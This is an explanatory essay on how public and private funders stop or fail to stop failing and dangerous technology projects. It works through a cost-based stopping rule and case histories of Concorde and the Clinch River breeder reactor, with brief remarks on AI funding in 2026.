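# How Governments and Investors Stop, or Fail to Stop, Failing and Dangerous Technology Projects

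## How a project is paid for and who can stop it

Large technology projects get their money mainly from governments or private investors. The United States, France and Japan paid for their experimental nuclear reactors out of taxes and borrowing, while investors hoping for a profit funded most driverless-car companies. When costs rise, the expected customers do not appear, or the machine turns out to be dangerous, someone must decide whether to keep paying. Some governments went on for years after the case for a project had collapsed, while many private ventures ended soon after a lender or parent company refused them more money. But legislatures have also cancelled programs that were well under way, and investors have kept hopeless companies alive.

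The comparison matters for artificial intelligence because private companies and their investors pay for most of its development, and in autumn 2026 some of those investors began to hold back. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion in commitments. A large European bank was also nearing the limit of what it could lend to technology companies. Firms with good credit ratings could still borrow, and analysts at Bank of America considered capital ample for them. Governments were discussing whether to buy stakes in AI companies, guarantee their debts or limit the pace of their work. If a shortage of money reliably ended dangerous projects, governments could leave much of the job of stopping them to investors.

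### Public money

In the United States, appropriations fund public projects. An appropriation is a legislature's grant of public money to a program, usually renewed each year. It allows an agency to sign contracts and other agreements that the Treasury must honor.

*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the yearly cycle. The president sends Congress a budget request, due in early February, and each agency then sends a detailed justification that includes how it used the previous year's money. The House and Senate each have twelve appropriations subcommittees, which hold hearings, question officials and draft one bill each. The full committee and then the whole chamber can amend each bill. If the regular bills aren't finished when the fiscal year begins on October 1, Congress can provide temporary funding through a continuing resolution.

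Congress can end a project by refusing it money in the next appropriations bill, but members find it hard to single out one project. One bill covers all of energy and water development, for example, and since 2017 the House has often voted on several bills at once. The House Rules Committee also chooses in advance which amendments members may offer. A member who wants to stop one reactor has to get an amendment past that committee and win the vote, or oppose a bill that pays for many other things.

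The president and the agencies may not spend more than Congress appropriates, and with few exceptions they may not spend less. Under a 1974 law, the president can propose to cancel money that Congress has granted and can withhold it for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress does not pass a bill agreeing to the cancellation in that time, the president must release the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains the law in *Impoundment Control Act*.

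President Trump tested this limit in September 2026, when he moved to cancel more than $800 million with five days of the fiscal year left, so that the money would expire before Congress could act. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that GAO considers this maneuver, called a "pocket rescission", illegal. A year earlier, Trump had blocked $4.9 billion of foreign aid in the same way, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene, giving weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. The 2026 cuts targeted immigrant services and diversity programs. If the courts allow them too, a president could probably end a domestic technology program that Congress wants to keep.

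Contractors do most of the building work on a public project, and the agency has a strong power to stop them. Federal contracts usually contain a clause that lets the government terminate them "for convenience", a practice that goes back to the Civil War. The Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) lists reasons that courts have accepted, including higher costs than expected and a simple change of plan. The contractor must stop work at once and end its own subcontracts. The government pays for the work already done, with a reasonable profit on it, and for the cost of winding up. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* explains that the government generally does not owe the profit the contractor expected on the rest, though a contractor that can prove bad faith may recover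 it. These payments, together with expenses such as site clean-up and severance pay, make up the termination cost.

Ending a contract does not end the program, because the appropriation remains and the agency must still spend it on the purpose Congress named.

American law thus makes it fairly cheap to stop a project once Congress has decided to. When a program lasted too long, there must be another cause, such as a soft budget constraint, the expectation that a funder will pay again if a project overruns or fails. Governments that build something together can also give up the right to withdraw, as Britain and France did in their treaty to build the supersonic airliner Concorde.

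### Private money

A private project can get money from equity investors, lenders or a parent company. Equity investors buy shares and gain only if the company becomes more valuable. Lenders receive interest and repayment on fixed terms. They tend to avoid very uncertain projects because they can lose money if a project fails but earn nothing extra if it does very well. When a loan falls due, they can refuse to replace it. A parent company's managers pay for a project from the company's own funds and can close it themselves.

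Young technology companies mostly rely on staged financing, in which funders release money in rounds and can decline to pay for the next one. Venture capital firms, which specialize in such companies, tie each round to a milestone, such as proof that the technology works or that people will buy the product. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) uses a small calculation to show why staging is so valuable to these firms. Suppose a product would cost $11 million to bring to market and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion, but is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is $10 million, which is less than it would cost, so nobody should pay for it outright.

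Suppose there is a preliminary test that the product has a one in ten chance of passing. If it passes, its chance of success rises to 10 percent. If it doesn't, the product is certain to fail. Investing $11 million after a pass brings an expected return of $100 million, a gain of $89 million. A one in ten chance of that gain is worth $8.9 million, so an investor can sensibly spend up to that much on the test alone. All of this value comes from being able to abandon the product if it fails the test.

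Investors use that freedom often. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) found that about 55 percent of American startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the money invested, and these produced about half of all the returns. Investors could not tell in advance which companies these would be. At one successful firm, the scores that partners gave startups when first investing had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. Monitoring partly makes up for this. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) found, in a sample of 794 companies, that investors checked on companies more often in industries with few physical assets and heavy research spending, where outsiders find it hardest to judge progress.

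A private venture may have no single person with the power to stop it. Each investor controls only its own money, although venture contracts often also give investors the right to replace the chief executive. Investor exit happens when lenders, shareholders or a parent company refuse to supply more money. It closes a company once its cash runs out and nobody else provides funding.

An annual appropriation resembles a funding round in that the money runs out on a known date and someone has to vote for more. But legislators vote on a yearly schedule, whether or not the project has passed any test, and the money is taxpayers'. Venture investors decide on one company at a time. Kerr and colleagues note that they also often bring in a new investor at each round so that an outsider judges the company afresh.

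Private funders can stop a bad project too late or stop a good one by mistake. Large corporations struggle to end failing experiments, partly because managers fear for their careers and partly because the parent company can always keep paying for a while. A project with a rich parent resembles a government program in this respect. When capital becomes scarce across an industry, even a healthy company may be unable to raise its next round, so a company's closing is weak evidence that its technology was unsound. Investors can protect a company from such a shortage by paying more at the start, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that investors who do this give up some of their ability to abandon a bad project.

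### When it pays to stop

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. It should play no part in the choice between finishing and stopping, because it is the same either way. Three other quantities do matter. Let B be the value of the project on completion, C the cost to complete it (what must still be spent, leaving out what has been spent) and T the termination cost. Finishing leaves the funder with B − C. Stopping leaves it with −T. Continuing therefore pays only if

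B > C − T.

Suppose a government has spent $6 billion on a plant that needs another $4 billion to finish and would then be worth $3 billion. Finishing it would lose a further $1 billion. If stopping would cost $0.5 billion, the government should stop. If penalties and clean-up would raise the cost of stopping to $1.5 billion, finishing would be cheaper. The $6 billion already spent does not affect the answer in either case.

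People who continue a project because of what they have already put into it commit the sunk cost fallacy, also known as the Concorde fallacy. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cautions against applying the label too readily, because past spending can be evidence about the remaining cost. If a project has used up its budget and is still unfinished, funders have reason to expect the rest to cost more than estimated too. If engineers estimated $4 billion last year, have spent $2 billion since and now estimate $4 billion again, a careful funder will assume that more than $4 billion remains to be spent. Otherwise the project can seem worth continuing every year and never be finished.

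The formula also gives promoters of a weak project a reason to start quickly and spend early. A project that will cost $10 billion and be worth $5 billion should never begin, but once the government has spent $6 billion, finishing becomes the right choice because it will cost only $4 billion more.

The answer also depends on whose costs are counted. Shareholders who walk away usually lose only what they have already put in, so for them T is close to zero. A government has to settle with its contractors and clean up the site. This higher T makes finishing more attractive, so it is sometimes rational for a government to continue a project.

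### Failing projects and dangerous projects

So far the sums have included only the funder's own gains and losses. External harm is damage borne by people who neither own nor fund the project, such as the neighbors of a chemical plant. Let H be the expected external harm that stopping would avoid, that is, the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability. For society as a whole, continuing is worthwhile only if

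B − H > C − T.

Suppose a plant will be worth $5 billion when finished, needs $4 billion more, and would cost $0.5 billion to abandon. It also has a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage to its neighbors, so the expected harm, H, is $2 billion. Finishing the plant takes $3.5 billion more than abandoning it. An owner who leaves out the harm compares that with the plant's $5 billion value and continues. Subtracting the harm reduces the value to $3 billion, so society would do better to stop.

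An investor ignores H unless the law makes the investor liable for it, and even liability may not be enough. If the company that owns the plant has only $3 billion to pay claims, its expected loss from the accident is 10 percent of that, or $0.3 billion. It will still continue, because 4.7 is greater than 3.5.

A project is failing if it will cost more than it returns, and dangerous if it harms people who did not choose the risk. A project can be failing, dangerous, both or neither.

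| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Failing** | Investors leave because of the losses, and stopping is the right result. | Investors leave because of the losses, possibly after the harm has happened. |
| **Succeeding** | Investors normally stay, though a general shortage of capital can still close the project. | Investors stay. Stopping it takes liability, regulation or a public decision. |

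Withdrawing investment works as intended when a project is failing but safe. It can also end a failing project that is dangerous, but only by coincidence, and the timing depends on how long the company's cash lasts. It cannot be relied on to stop a dangerous project that makes money, as a highly profitable AI system that endangered the public would, because profits attract more investment.

Governments can take H into account even when no court would make them pay. They do not always do so, particularly when they are promoting the technology themselves or when much of the risk falls on other countries. Both conditions apply to breeder reactors.

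A breeder reactor is designed to make more plutonium fuel than it consumes. Almost all natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. When its nucleus absorbs a neutron, it changes in steps into plutonium-239, which can. The core of a breeder contains plutonium mixed with uranium, and a "blanket" of more uranium surrounds it, where neutrons escaping from the core create new plutonium. Breeding is quickest with fast neutrons. Water slows neutrons down, so engineers have cooled these reactors with liquid sodium, which works at low pressure but burns in air and reacts violently with water. Russia's BN-600 reactor had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, and 14 of them caused fires, according to Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*. Losing coolant stops the chain reaction in a water-cooled reactor but strengthens it in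 most breeder designs, and a collapsing core could blow itself apart in a small nuclear explosion. Experts disagree about whether such a blast could break through the containment building. To recycle the plutonium, operators must first separate it from the intensely radioactive waste in used fuel, and separated plutonium is much easier to turn into weapons. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with the first plutonium it had separated for its breeder program.

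Breeders also did badly as investments. Governments wanted them because they expected uranium to run short, but it proved abundant. The demonstration reactors typically cost more than twice as much to build per unit of generating capacity as water-cooled reactors. In the overview chapter of the volume by Cochran and colleagues, Frank von Hippel concludes that breeders are unlikely to compete unless uranium becomes extraordinarily expensive. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on Russia, does not share his pessimism. By von Hippel's account, the breeder programs were both failing and dangerous.

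Concorde was a failing but safe project. It was noisy, but it did not seriously endanger the public and was far less risky than a breeder reactor. It is relevant here because Britain and France kept paying for its development long after the commercial case had gone.

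## Concorde, 1962 to 2003: a treaty with no cancellation clause

Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound. Britain and France agreed to build it in November 1962, and airlines flew it from January 1976 until 2003. The engineers succeeded, but no airline outside the two countries bought one. British ministers doubted from the start that it would pay, and for ten years they repeatedly considered cancelling it.

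### The agreement of 1962

The British minister Aubrey Jones proposed a joint supersonic airliner to the French in June 1959. In 1998 he told a meeting of people who had worked on Concorde that one reason was that the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, kept cancelling aircraft and would find it harder to cancel one shared with another country. Owen published the discussion, along with Cabinet papers from the time, in *Concorde* (2002).

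In 1962 officials expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million, which Britain and France would split equally. A committee of ministers warned the Cabinet that the project could not be justified on normal economic grounds, and that sales might fall well short of 170 aircraft. Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline expected to fly Concorde, would risk their own money on it. The government agreed to pay for nearly everything, so no private investor could end the project by withdrawing. Peter Baldwin, then in the Cabinet secretariat, remembered that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settled the matter by refusing to let President de Gaulle build the aircraft alone.

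The treaty's seven short articles commit the two governments to share the work, spending and sales equally, but set no cost ceiling, no review date and no terms on which either country could leave. The omission was deliberate. Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating, told an official that nobody could start something so big with the French on the assumption that it would be stopped. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British had expected France to be the one to back out. In 1973 a parliamentary committee criticized the governments for committing themselves to the whole project at once, rather than in stages with points at which they could withdraw.

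### Labour's attempt to withdraw

By June 1964 the estimated cost had reached at least £275 million, according to a secret brief for Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home, now online at The National Archives. The Conservative Cabinet decided that, for political reasons, it could not withdraw, and it postponed the question. Labour won the election that October and inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit. Ten days after taking office, it announced that it wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently, but ministers intended to cancel it and had not consulted the French.

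The new British government had inherited an international treaty rather than a commercial contract, and a country that withdrew could face heavy penalties (Johnman and Lynch, 2002, *A Treaty too Far?*). France could sue at the International Court of Justice in The Hague. Denza, who researched the likely damages, found that Britain would have to compensate France for any losses its withdrawal caused. In effect, France could finish the aircraft, take all the credit and send Britain half the bill. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, recalled firm legal advice that Britain would lose the case and might owe £200 million. In January 1965 the government announced that it would stand by the treaty.

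Under the stopping rule, continuing made sense only if B > C − T, where B is the value of the finished aircraft, C is the cost to complete it and T is the cost of termination. Britain's half of £275 million was about £138 million, and it had spent little of that by late 1964, so C was roughly £130 million. The best guide to B is a 1966 Cabinet Office brief, which estimated that Britain would get back at most £35 million even if 150 aircraft were sold. If Britain was certain to owe £200 million in damages, C − T was minus £70 million, and finishing was cheaper than stopping even if the aircraft turned out to be worthless. If France would never have sued, T was close to zero and Britain should have stopped.

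The choice therefore depended on how likely Britain was to be sued and lose. With damages of £200 million, Jenkins's figure, continuing was better if that probability was above about 48 percent. But £200 million looks high for 1964. Denza's principle implies damages of about £130 million. Jenkins may have been remembering a later number, because £200 million appears in Cabinet minutes from January 1968, when Concorde had become much more expensive. With damages of £130 million, continuing was better only if the probability was above 73 percent.

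Those involved disagreed about what France would have done. Handel Davies, a British official who spoke to his French counterpart after the first meeting in Paris, had no doubt that French officials would have gone to court. Jenkins later heard from senior sources that France had been about to give up. M. J. Michell, who joined the British government's Concorde staff in 1969, learned many years later that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose. Ministers' fear was reasonable given the advice they had, but they never tested it. Jenkins thought they could have arranged "a quiet funeral" if they had approached the French privately.

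As Concorde's cost rose, so did the damages Britain expected to pay for leaving, so it became no easier to leave. In January 1968 ministers thought that cancelling would save about £200 million but cost £200 million in damages and £50 million in payments to British firms, a net loss of £50 million. If they waited until 1969 and airlines still had not placed orders, Britain might have legal grounds to leave without paying damages. Leaving then would cost £150 million, with £100 million going to further work and the same £50 million to British firms. That was cheaper than either stopping at once or finishing, and the Cabinet chose to wait.

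Tony Benn, then technology minister, wanted France to agree that the project would continue only if Concorde received a minimum number of orders. He championed the aircraft in public while warning the Cabinet that no airline had committed to buying it, according to the Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*. In September 1968, Benn and the French transport minister agreed in an exchange of letters to judge Concorde by its commercial prospects. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* reports that by the end of 1969 the two governments disagreed about what the letters meant.

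### Europe, jobs and the decision of 1974

British governments also wanted to join the European Economic Community, but France vetoed their entry in 1963 and again in 1967. In July 1967 Burke Trend, the head of the Cabinet Office, doubted that abandoning Concorde would increase French opposition, since continuing the project had not reduced it. But British diplomats advised in 1968 that most of the other member countries would react badly to a withdrawal from the project.

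The question of cancelling Concorde returned after the Conservatives won the 1970 election under Edward Heath. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) uses government archives to show what officials told ministers that summer. Staff at the Ministry of Technology thought that scrapping Concorde would save about £150 million, and Foreign Office officials expected it to have little effect on the Common Market negotiations. The ministers responsible for technology and trade left much of this advice out of their Cabinet papers. The attorney-general estimated the damages at between £40 million and £230 million, a range too wide to establish whether cancelling would save money.

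Heath kept the project going. In November 1971 Lord Rothschild, who ran a new unit giving the Cabinet independent advice, called Concorde "a commercial disaster" but recommended continuing for political reasons. Britain joined the Common Market in January 1973, so ministers no longer needed Concorde to help the country get in.

That same month Pan American, the leading American international airline, gave up its place in the queue for Concorde. Other airlines followed, until only the British and French state airlines remained in the queue. By the end of the year the manufacturers accepted that the existing design would sell about 40 aircraft. They asked for another £150 million to make a quieter version with a longer range. They forecast at least 130 sales, but officials from five British departments and agencies did not believe them.

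Labour returned to power in March 1974, with Benn now responsible for industry. He published the officials' figures for five options, from immediate cancellation to a larger program. In Cabinet, the finance minister, Denis Healey, called the economic case for cancelling overwhelming. Officials reported that the aircraft industry had plenty of other work and would be largely unaffected by cancellation.

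Legal advice may no longer have been an obstacle by then. Denza recalled advising that Britain could leave because the jump in oil prices and the loss of customers had fundamentally changed the circumstances. If Denza was right, T had fallen sharply and the case for stopping was much stronger than in 1964. But Ken Binning, the official in charge of Concorde at the time, remembered that people still thought a claim for damages was very likely, and Sakade found that Benn was still warning the Cabinet about the legal risk in March.

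Jobs were another reason not to cancel. Concorde employed more than 24,000 people in Britain in the early 1970s, many of them at Filton, near Bristol. Brian Trubshaw, the chief British test pilot, recalled a mass meeting there at which Benn was handed a note that read "your job depends on us". Benn, a Bristol member of Parliament, fought hard for Concorde in the Cabinet. Jenkins attributed this to Benn's constituency, but a reader pointed out in a letter to the London Review of Books (2002) that the constituency did not include Filton. The French government had similar worries about Toulouse. Henri Perrier, a French flight-test engineer, thought that more than 90 percent of the French public opposed cancellation.

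In June 1974 Prime Minister Harold Wilson asked the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, whether France would agree to abandon Concorde, and Chirac said no. On July 19 Wilson and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to complete the 16 aircraft already approved, but Britain refused to commit to any more. According to Binning, they reached the agreement in 15 minutes and spoke of honor. Kelsey considers it a cancellation in disguise, since planners in the mid-1960s had expected to build 150. The agreement stopped further production without either government breaking the treaty.

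### The bill and the years in service

The estimates below are in the prices of their time. The first four cover development, and the last covers all public spending. Watkins's *The Concorde Supersonic Transport* attributes about a third of the increase up to 1973 to inflation, another third to extra development work and a fifth to errors in the original estimates.

| Date | Cost to both governments | Stage of the project | Source |
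|---|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | Treaty signed | Owen |
| June 1964 | At least £275 million | Conservatives postpone a decision | The National Archives |
| July 1967 | £550–600 million | Airlines have reserved 74 places in the queue | Owen |
| 1973 | £1,065 million | Pan American and others withdraw | Watkins |
| Final | More than £1,700 million | 16 production aircraft built, 9 sold | Owen |

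British taxpayers paid about £880 million of the total. British Airways, BOAC's successor, bought five aircraft and Air France bought four. The governments could not sell another five, gave them to the two airlines, and kept two more for testing. In 1979 Britain wrote off what British Airways had paid, in return for 80 percent of any future Concorde profits.

In 1977 the economist David Henderson, who had worked in the aviation ministry in the 1960s, published a cost-benefit analysis of Concorde and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British nuclear design that no other country bought. Kelsey reports that Henderson estimated the two programs had together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or around £33 billion in 2023 prices, and called them two of the three worst civil investment decisions in history. Henderson partly blamed the government's own engineers, who dominated the advice ministers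 received. Kelsey agrees that the engineers had great influence but found that by 1970 the officials wanted to cancel and the ministers did not.

Concorde's defenders point to benefits that its accounts leave out. Guy Smith, who sold the engines, argued that France learned from Concorde how to build large airliners and used that knowledge at Airbus. Britain gained less. It left the Airbus program in 1969, and in 1970 it dropped a British wide-bodied airliner, partly because it could not afford both it and Concorde. A 1971 survey of Concorde's suppliers found that most had done fairly ordinary work.

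Francis Spufford, writing in the London Review of Books, describes how a parliamentary committee looked at Concorde's costs again in 1981, by which time the government had spent £849 million. In March, officials estimated that cancelling Concorde would cost £47.5 million, less than the £56.7 million needed to keep it in service for about five more years. By December, they had cut planned spending on spare parts and testing, and British Airways expected to make a profit. They now estimated that continuing would cost £5.9 million and cancelling £34.2 million. The committee did not believe the new figures, but British Airways soon did better than they implied. It raised fares after discovering that its first-class passengers thought Concorde tickets cost much more than they did.

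The British government then set a date for its payments to end, which it had failed to do in 1964. France agreed that contracts with British Airways could replace Britain's duties under the treaty. The airline paid £16.5 million for the stock of spare parts and an end to the profit-sharing deal, and took over the support costs in 1984.

In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Flights resumed in November 2001, but demand was weak and maintenance was becoming more expensive. Both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003.

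### The "Concorde fallacy"

The phrase "Concorde fallacy" comes from biology. In 1972 Robert Trivers argued that a parent that has invested heavily in its young has more to lose by deserting them. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle (1976), in *Parental Investment, Mate Desertion and a Fallacy*, replied that past investment is irrelevant, and that the parent should compare how much more investment these young need with how much it would take to start again. They likened the mistake to a government's reluctance to abandon a supersonic airliner because it has already spent so much, and biologists came to name the fallacy after Concorde.

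Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people make this mistake. They asked one group to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 (85 percent) chose to spend the remaining money on finishing theirs. A second group was asked whether to spend $1 million on such a plane, given the same rival but no earlier investment. Of 60 people, 10 (17 percent) said yes.

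Another of their experiments measured real behavior. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theater were randomly assigned to pay $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price attended an average of 4.1 plays, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. All three groups held the same tickets, so the price they had paid should have made no difference. In the second half of the season, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

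These results are good evidence that past spending influences people. But participants in the experiments could abandon the plane or skip a play without paying a penalty, whereas Britain expected a very large one for stopping.

### Does the name fit?

Some evidence suggests that past spending affected the British debate. In 1964 Richard Way, the most senior official at the aviation ministry, told the Treasury that Concorde should have been stopped before so much money and industrial effort had gone into it. Two years later Trend advised Wilson that the project had reached "the point of no return". Michell remembered a persistent feeling that all would be well if they could just get past the next obstacle.

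The Cabinet papers mostly suggest that Britain continued for reasons other than the money already spent. By mid-1966 it had spent only about £40 million of an expected £250 million, so Labour had little past spending to defend when it gave in to the treaty. In 1966 Trend argued for continuing because of the legal penalty, relations with Europe and the future of the aircraft industry. In January 1968 ministers compared future savings with future damages, as the stopping rule requires. In September 1970 Trend told Heath's Cabinet that even if it wrote off everything spent so far, it would not recover the remaining spending either. The Cabinet continued anyway, to avoid a court case and protect the Common Market negotiations. In 1974 the main reasons were jobs, prestige and France's refusal to agree to cancellation.

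"Concorde fallacy" therefore poorly describes what British ministers argued, although the papers don't rule out that some privately hated to admit the waste and found the treaty a convenient excuse. The label may suit France better. The Foreign Office believed that President Georges Pompidou thought cancellation would damage his own prestige as well as the country's, though this is a British interpretation of French motives.

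Ministers can ignore past spending and still choose badly. Sakade concludes from the negotiations of the 1970s that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty would have. Nobody can be sure, because no court ever set the penalty and Britain did not try to negotiate one. At the 1998 meeting, a former official asked Jenkins whether the government had considered offering France part of the £200 million to let Britain withdraw. Jenkins replied that nobody had seriously proposed it.

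## The Clinch River breeder reactor, 1970 to 1983

The Clinch River Breeder Reactor was a nuclear power plant that the United States planned to build at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to show that breeder reactors could supply electricity commercially. Congress authorized it in 1970 and refused further funding in October 1983. By then the project had cost about $1.7 billion, and workers had cleared the site but not built the reactor. No treaty committed the government to the project, whereas one had committed Britain to Concorde, and Congress voted on its funding every year. Even so, President Jimmy Carter failed to end it when he tried in 1977.

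### Origins and costs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear research until 1975, made the breeder its largest civilian power program in the 1960s. It intended the Clinch River plant, at about 350 megawatts, to be a step between its test reactors and a full-size commercial breeder.

President Richard Nixon took up the project in 1971. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski 2019) gives a political explanation. Henry Sokolski campaigned against the reactor as a Senate aide in the early 1980s, so his account is partisan, but here it relies on David Freeman, who had advised Nixon on energy. Freeman recalled a meeting at which Nixon asked the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, whether the breeder would be another supersonic transport, the American rival to Concorde that Congress was about to abandon. Seaborg said it would not, and Nixon replied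 that they would go ahead anyway. Freeman believed Nixon knew that the breeder might never pay, and Sokolski thinks Nixon wanted it for the jobs and the prestige.

The AEC first estimated that the reactor would cost $400 million, and electric utilities promised $257 million of it. Within a year the estimate had risen to $699 million, but the utilities did not raise their pledge. Their contract left the government to pay for almost all further increases.

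Later estimates are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions and include different costs. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) says the $699 million estimate was based on manufacturers' conceptual designs and a 1974 estimate of $1.7 billion on the first detailed designs. GAO (1981) explained that the $3.2 billion estimate from that year assumed regulators would resume licensing where they had stopped in 1977 and issue a construction permit in about three years. The regulators thought this would probably require Congress to exempt the project from environmental law. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) found that the next estimate, $3.6 billion, left out the cost of the plutonium fuel.

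Critics put the cost much higher. *The Clinch River Folly* (Sokolski, 1982), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, estimated $8 billion to $11 billion by adding interest, plutonium, likely delays and the plants needed to make and recycle the fuel. Interest was the largest item, at up to $4 billion. *Perils of Clinch River* (Science, 1982) reported that GAO put interest at $3.9 billion. A private utility would count interest on construction loans, so critics had good reason to include it. These added items explain the gap between $3.6 billion and $8 billion, so the gap does not show that the government's engineers had underestimated the construction work by half.

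| Date | Estimated total | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $400 million | The AEC's first estimate | *The Clinch River Folly* |
| 1972 | $699 million | Conceptual designs | Congressional Budget Office |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | Detailed designs, with operation in 1982 | Congressional Budget Office |
| 1977 | $2 billion | Operation in 1984 | GAO |
| 1981 | $3.2 billion | Operation in 1990, if licensing resumed smoothly | GAO |
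| December 1982 | $3.6 billion | Construction and components, but no plutonium | GAO |
| December 1982 | $8–11 billion | Critics' figure, with interest, plutonium, delays and fuel plants | *The Clinch River Folly* |
| September 1983 | More than $4 billion | Includes $1.7 billion already spent | Congressional Budget Office |

James McClure, the Idaho Republican who chaired the Senate Energy Committee, said in the final debate that these increases had almost exactly matched the general rise in prices (Congressional Record, 1983). In fact, consumer prices had risen about 2.5-fold since 1971 and the estimate about tenfold, although the later estimates also allowed for inflation up to 1990. McClure had more justification for blaming Carter for years of delay, but the estimate had already quadrupled by 1974, before Carter took office.

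### The uranium shortage that did not come

The AEC argued that the country needed breeders because nuclear power would grow so fast that uranium would run short. In 1974 it forecast about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, enough to produce four times as much electricity as the country actually used that year. The actual capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, 2009). The AEC thought American uranium could fuel fewer than 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary reactors, so its forecast made breeders essential, but the capacity that was actually built did not need them.

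The supply of uranium also grew. Its price rose in the mid-1970s, so companies prospected more and found large, rich deposits in Canada and Australia. By 1982, stocks outside the communist countries were nearly six times annual consumption, and American mines were closing for lack of buyers.

Breeders cost more to build than ordinary reactors and could recover the difference only by saving uranium, so cheap uranium made them uneconomic. Fuel accounted for 10 to 20 percent of the cost of electricity from an ordinary reactor. For example, if an ordinary reactor produces a unit of electricity for 10 cents, 6 cents might pay for building the plant and 1.5 cents for fuel. A breeder that costs 50 percent more to build would add 3 cents for construction and save only 1.5 cents, even if its fuel were free.

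Until late 1975 the AEC and its successor assumed that within 15 years breeders would cost no more to build than conventional reactors. In 1977 the government concluded that they would always cost 25 to 75 percent more.

Sokolski's *The Clinch River Folly* cited studies that estimated breeders would not break even until uranium reached $180 to $626 a pound, about ten or more times the price at the time. *Science* gave a lower range of $120 to $280, but the Department of Energy expected uranium to cost only $48 in 1995. Congress's researchers thought breeders were quite unlikely to be economic before 2020.

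### Why Carter could not stop it

Carter considered the project both dangerous and failing. According to GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979), he thought that breeders could help nuclear weapons spread, that the country had less need for breeders, and that Clinch River was small, expensive and out of date. India's 1974 nuclear test had made the spread of weapons an urgent concern. In spring 1977 Carter suspended licensing, which kept construction from starting. In May he proposed to temporarily withhold $31.8 million, and his officials told Congress that they would cancel the plant and complete only part of its design.

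Two senators who supported the reactor, Howard Baker of Tennessee and Henry Jackson of Washington, asked Elmer Staats, the Comptroller General and head of GAO, whether Carter could do this. Staats replied on June 23, 1977. He accepted the temporary withholding because the administration still meant to spend the money, but he ruled that spending it on winding down the project would be illegal.

The law that authorized the reactor allowed the government to sign contracts for the project only under criteria approved by a committee of Congress. In 1976 the committee approved criteria that called for a working power plant. Staats treated those criteria as part of the law. He therefore concluded that the money was for building and operating a breeder, and that Carter needed new legislation before he could spend it on dismantling the program.

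Staats also worried that a quick halt would take the decision away from Congress. Officials had estimated that stopping in July and restarting in December would add at least $346 million to the cost, or more than $1.1 billion if the plant had to move to another site. Congress might then have found it too expensive to restart the project.

GAO repeated its ruling in December 1977 and March 1978. By March 1978, Congress had passed a law setting aside $80 million specifically for Clinch River. Carter could block construction at the site but not stop the spending. He complained in his *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement* that the government was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on the project. Manufacturers kept making components, which the project stored in warehouses. This lasted until 1981, when President Ronald Reagan restarted licensing.

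### What the 1981 figures implied

Under the stopping rule, the project should continue only if B > C − T, where B is the value of the completed plant, C is the cost to complete it, and T is the cost to terminate it. GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) provides most of the numbers. About $1 billion was already sunk, C was about $2.2 billion, and T was between $248 million and $422 million. Finishing therefore made sense only if the plant would be worth more than about $1.8 billion to $1.95 billion, depending on T.

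The Department of Energy forecast that the plant would earn more than $8 billion, after operating costs, in the 25 years following a five-year demonstration. GAO thought less optimistic assumptions could reduce that by $3.6 billion. Either total seems to pass the test easily before discounting, but most of the money would not arrive until the twenty-first century. At the 6.75 percent interest rate that the Congressional Budget Office used, a dollar received in 25 years is worth about 20 cents today.

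The Congressional Budget Office allowed for this in 1983. It assumed that the reactor would open on time and on budget and earn $110 million a year for 30 years. Even so, it estimated that finishing the reactor with public money would leave the government about $1.1 billion worse off, not counting money already spent. Finishing would have been cheaper only if stopping cost more than that. GAO's highest estimate of the cost of stopping, made in 1981, was less than half as much. It did not include possible lawsuits by the utilities, but the utilities had contributed only $166 million by 1983, including interest.

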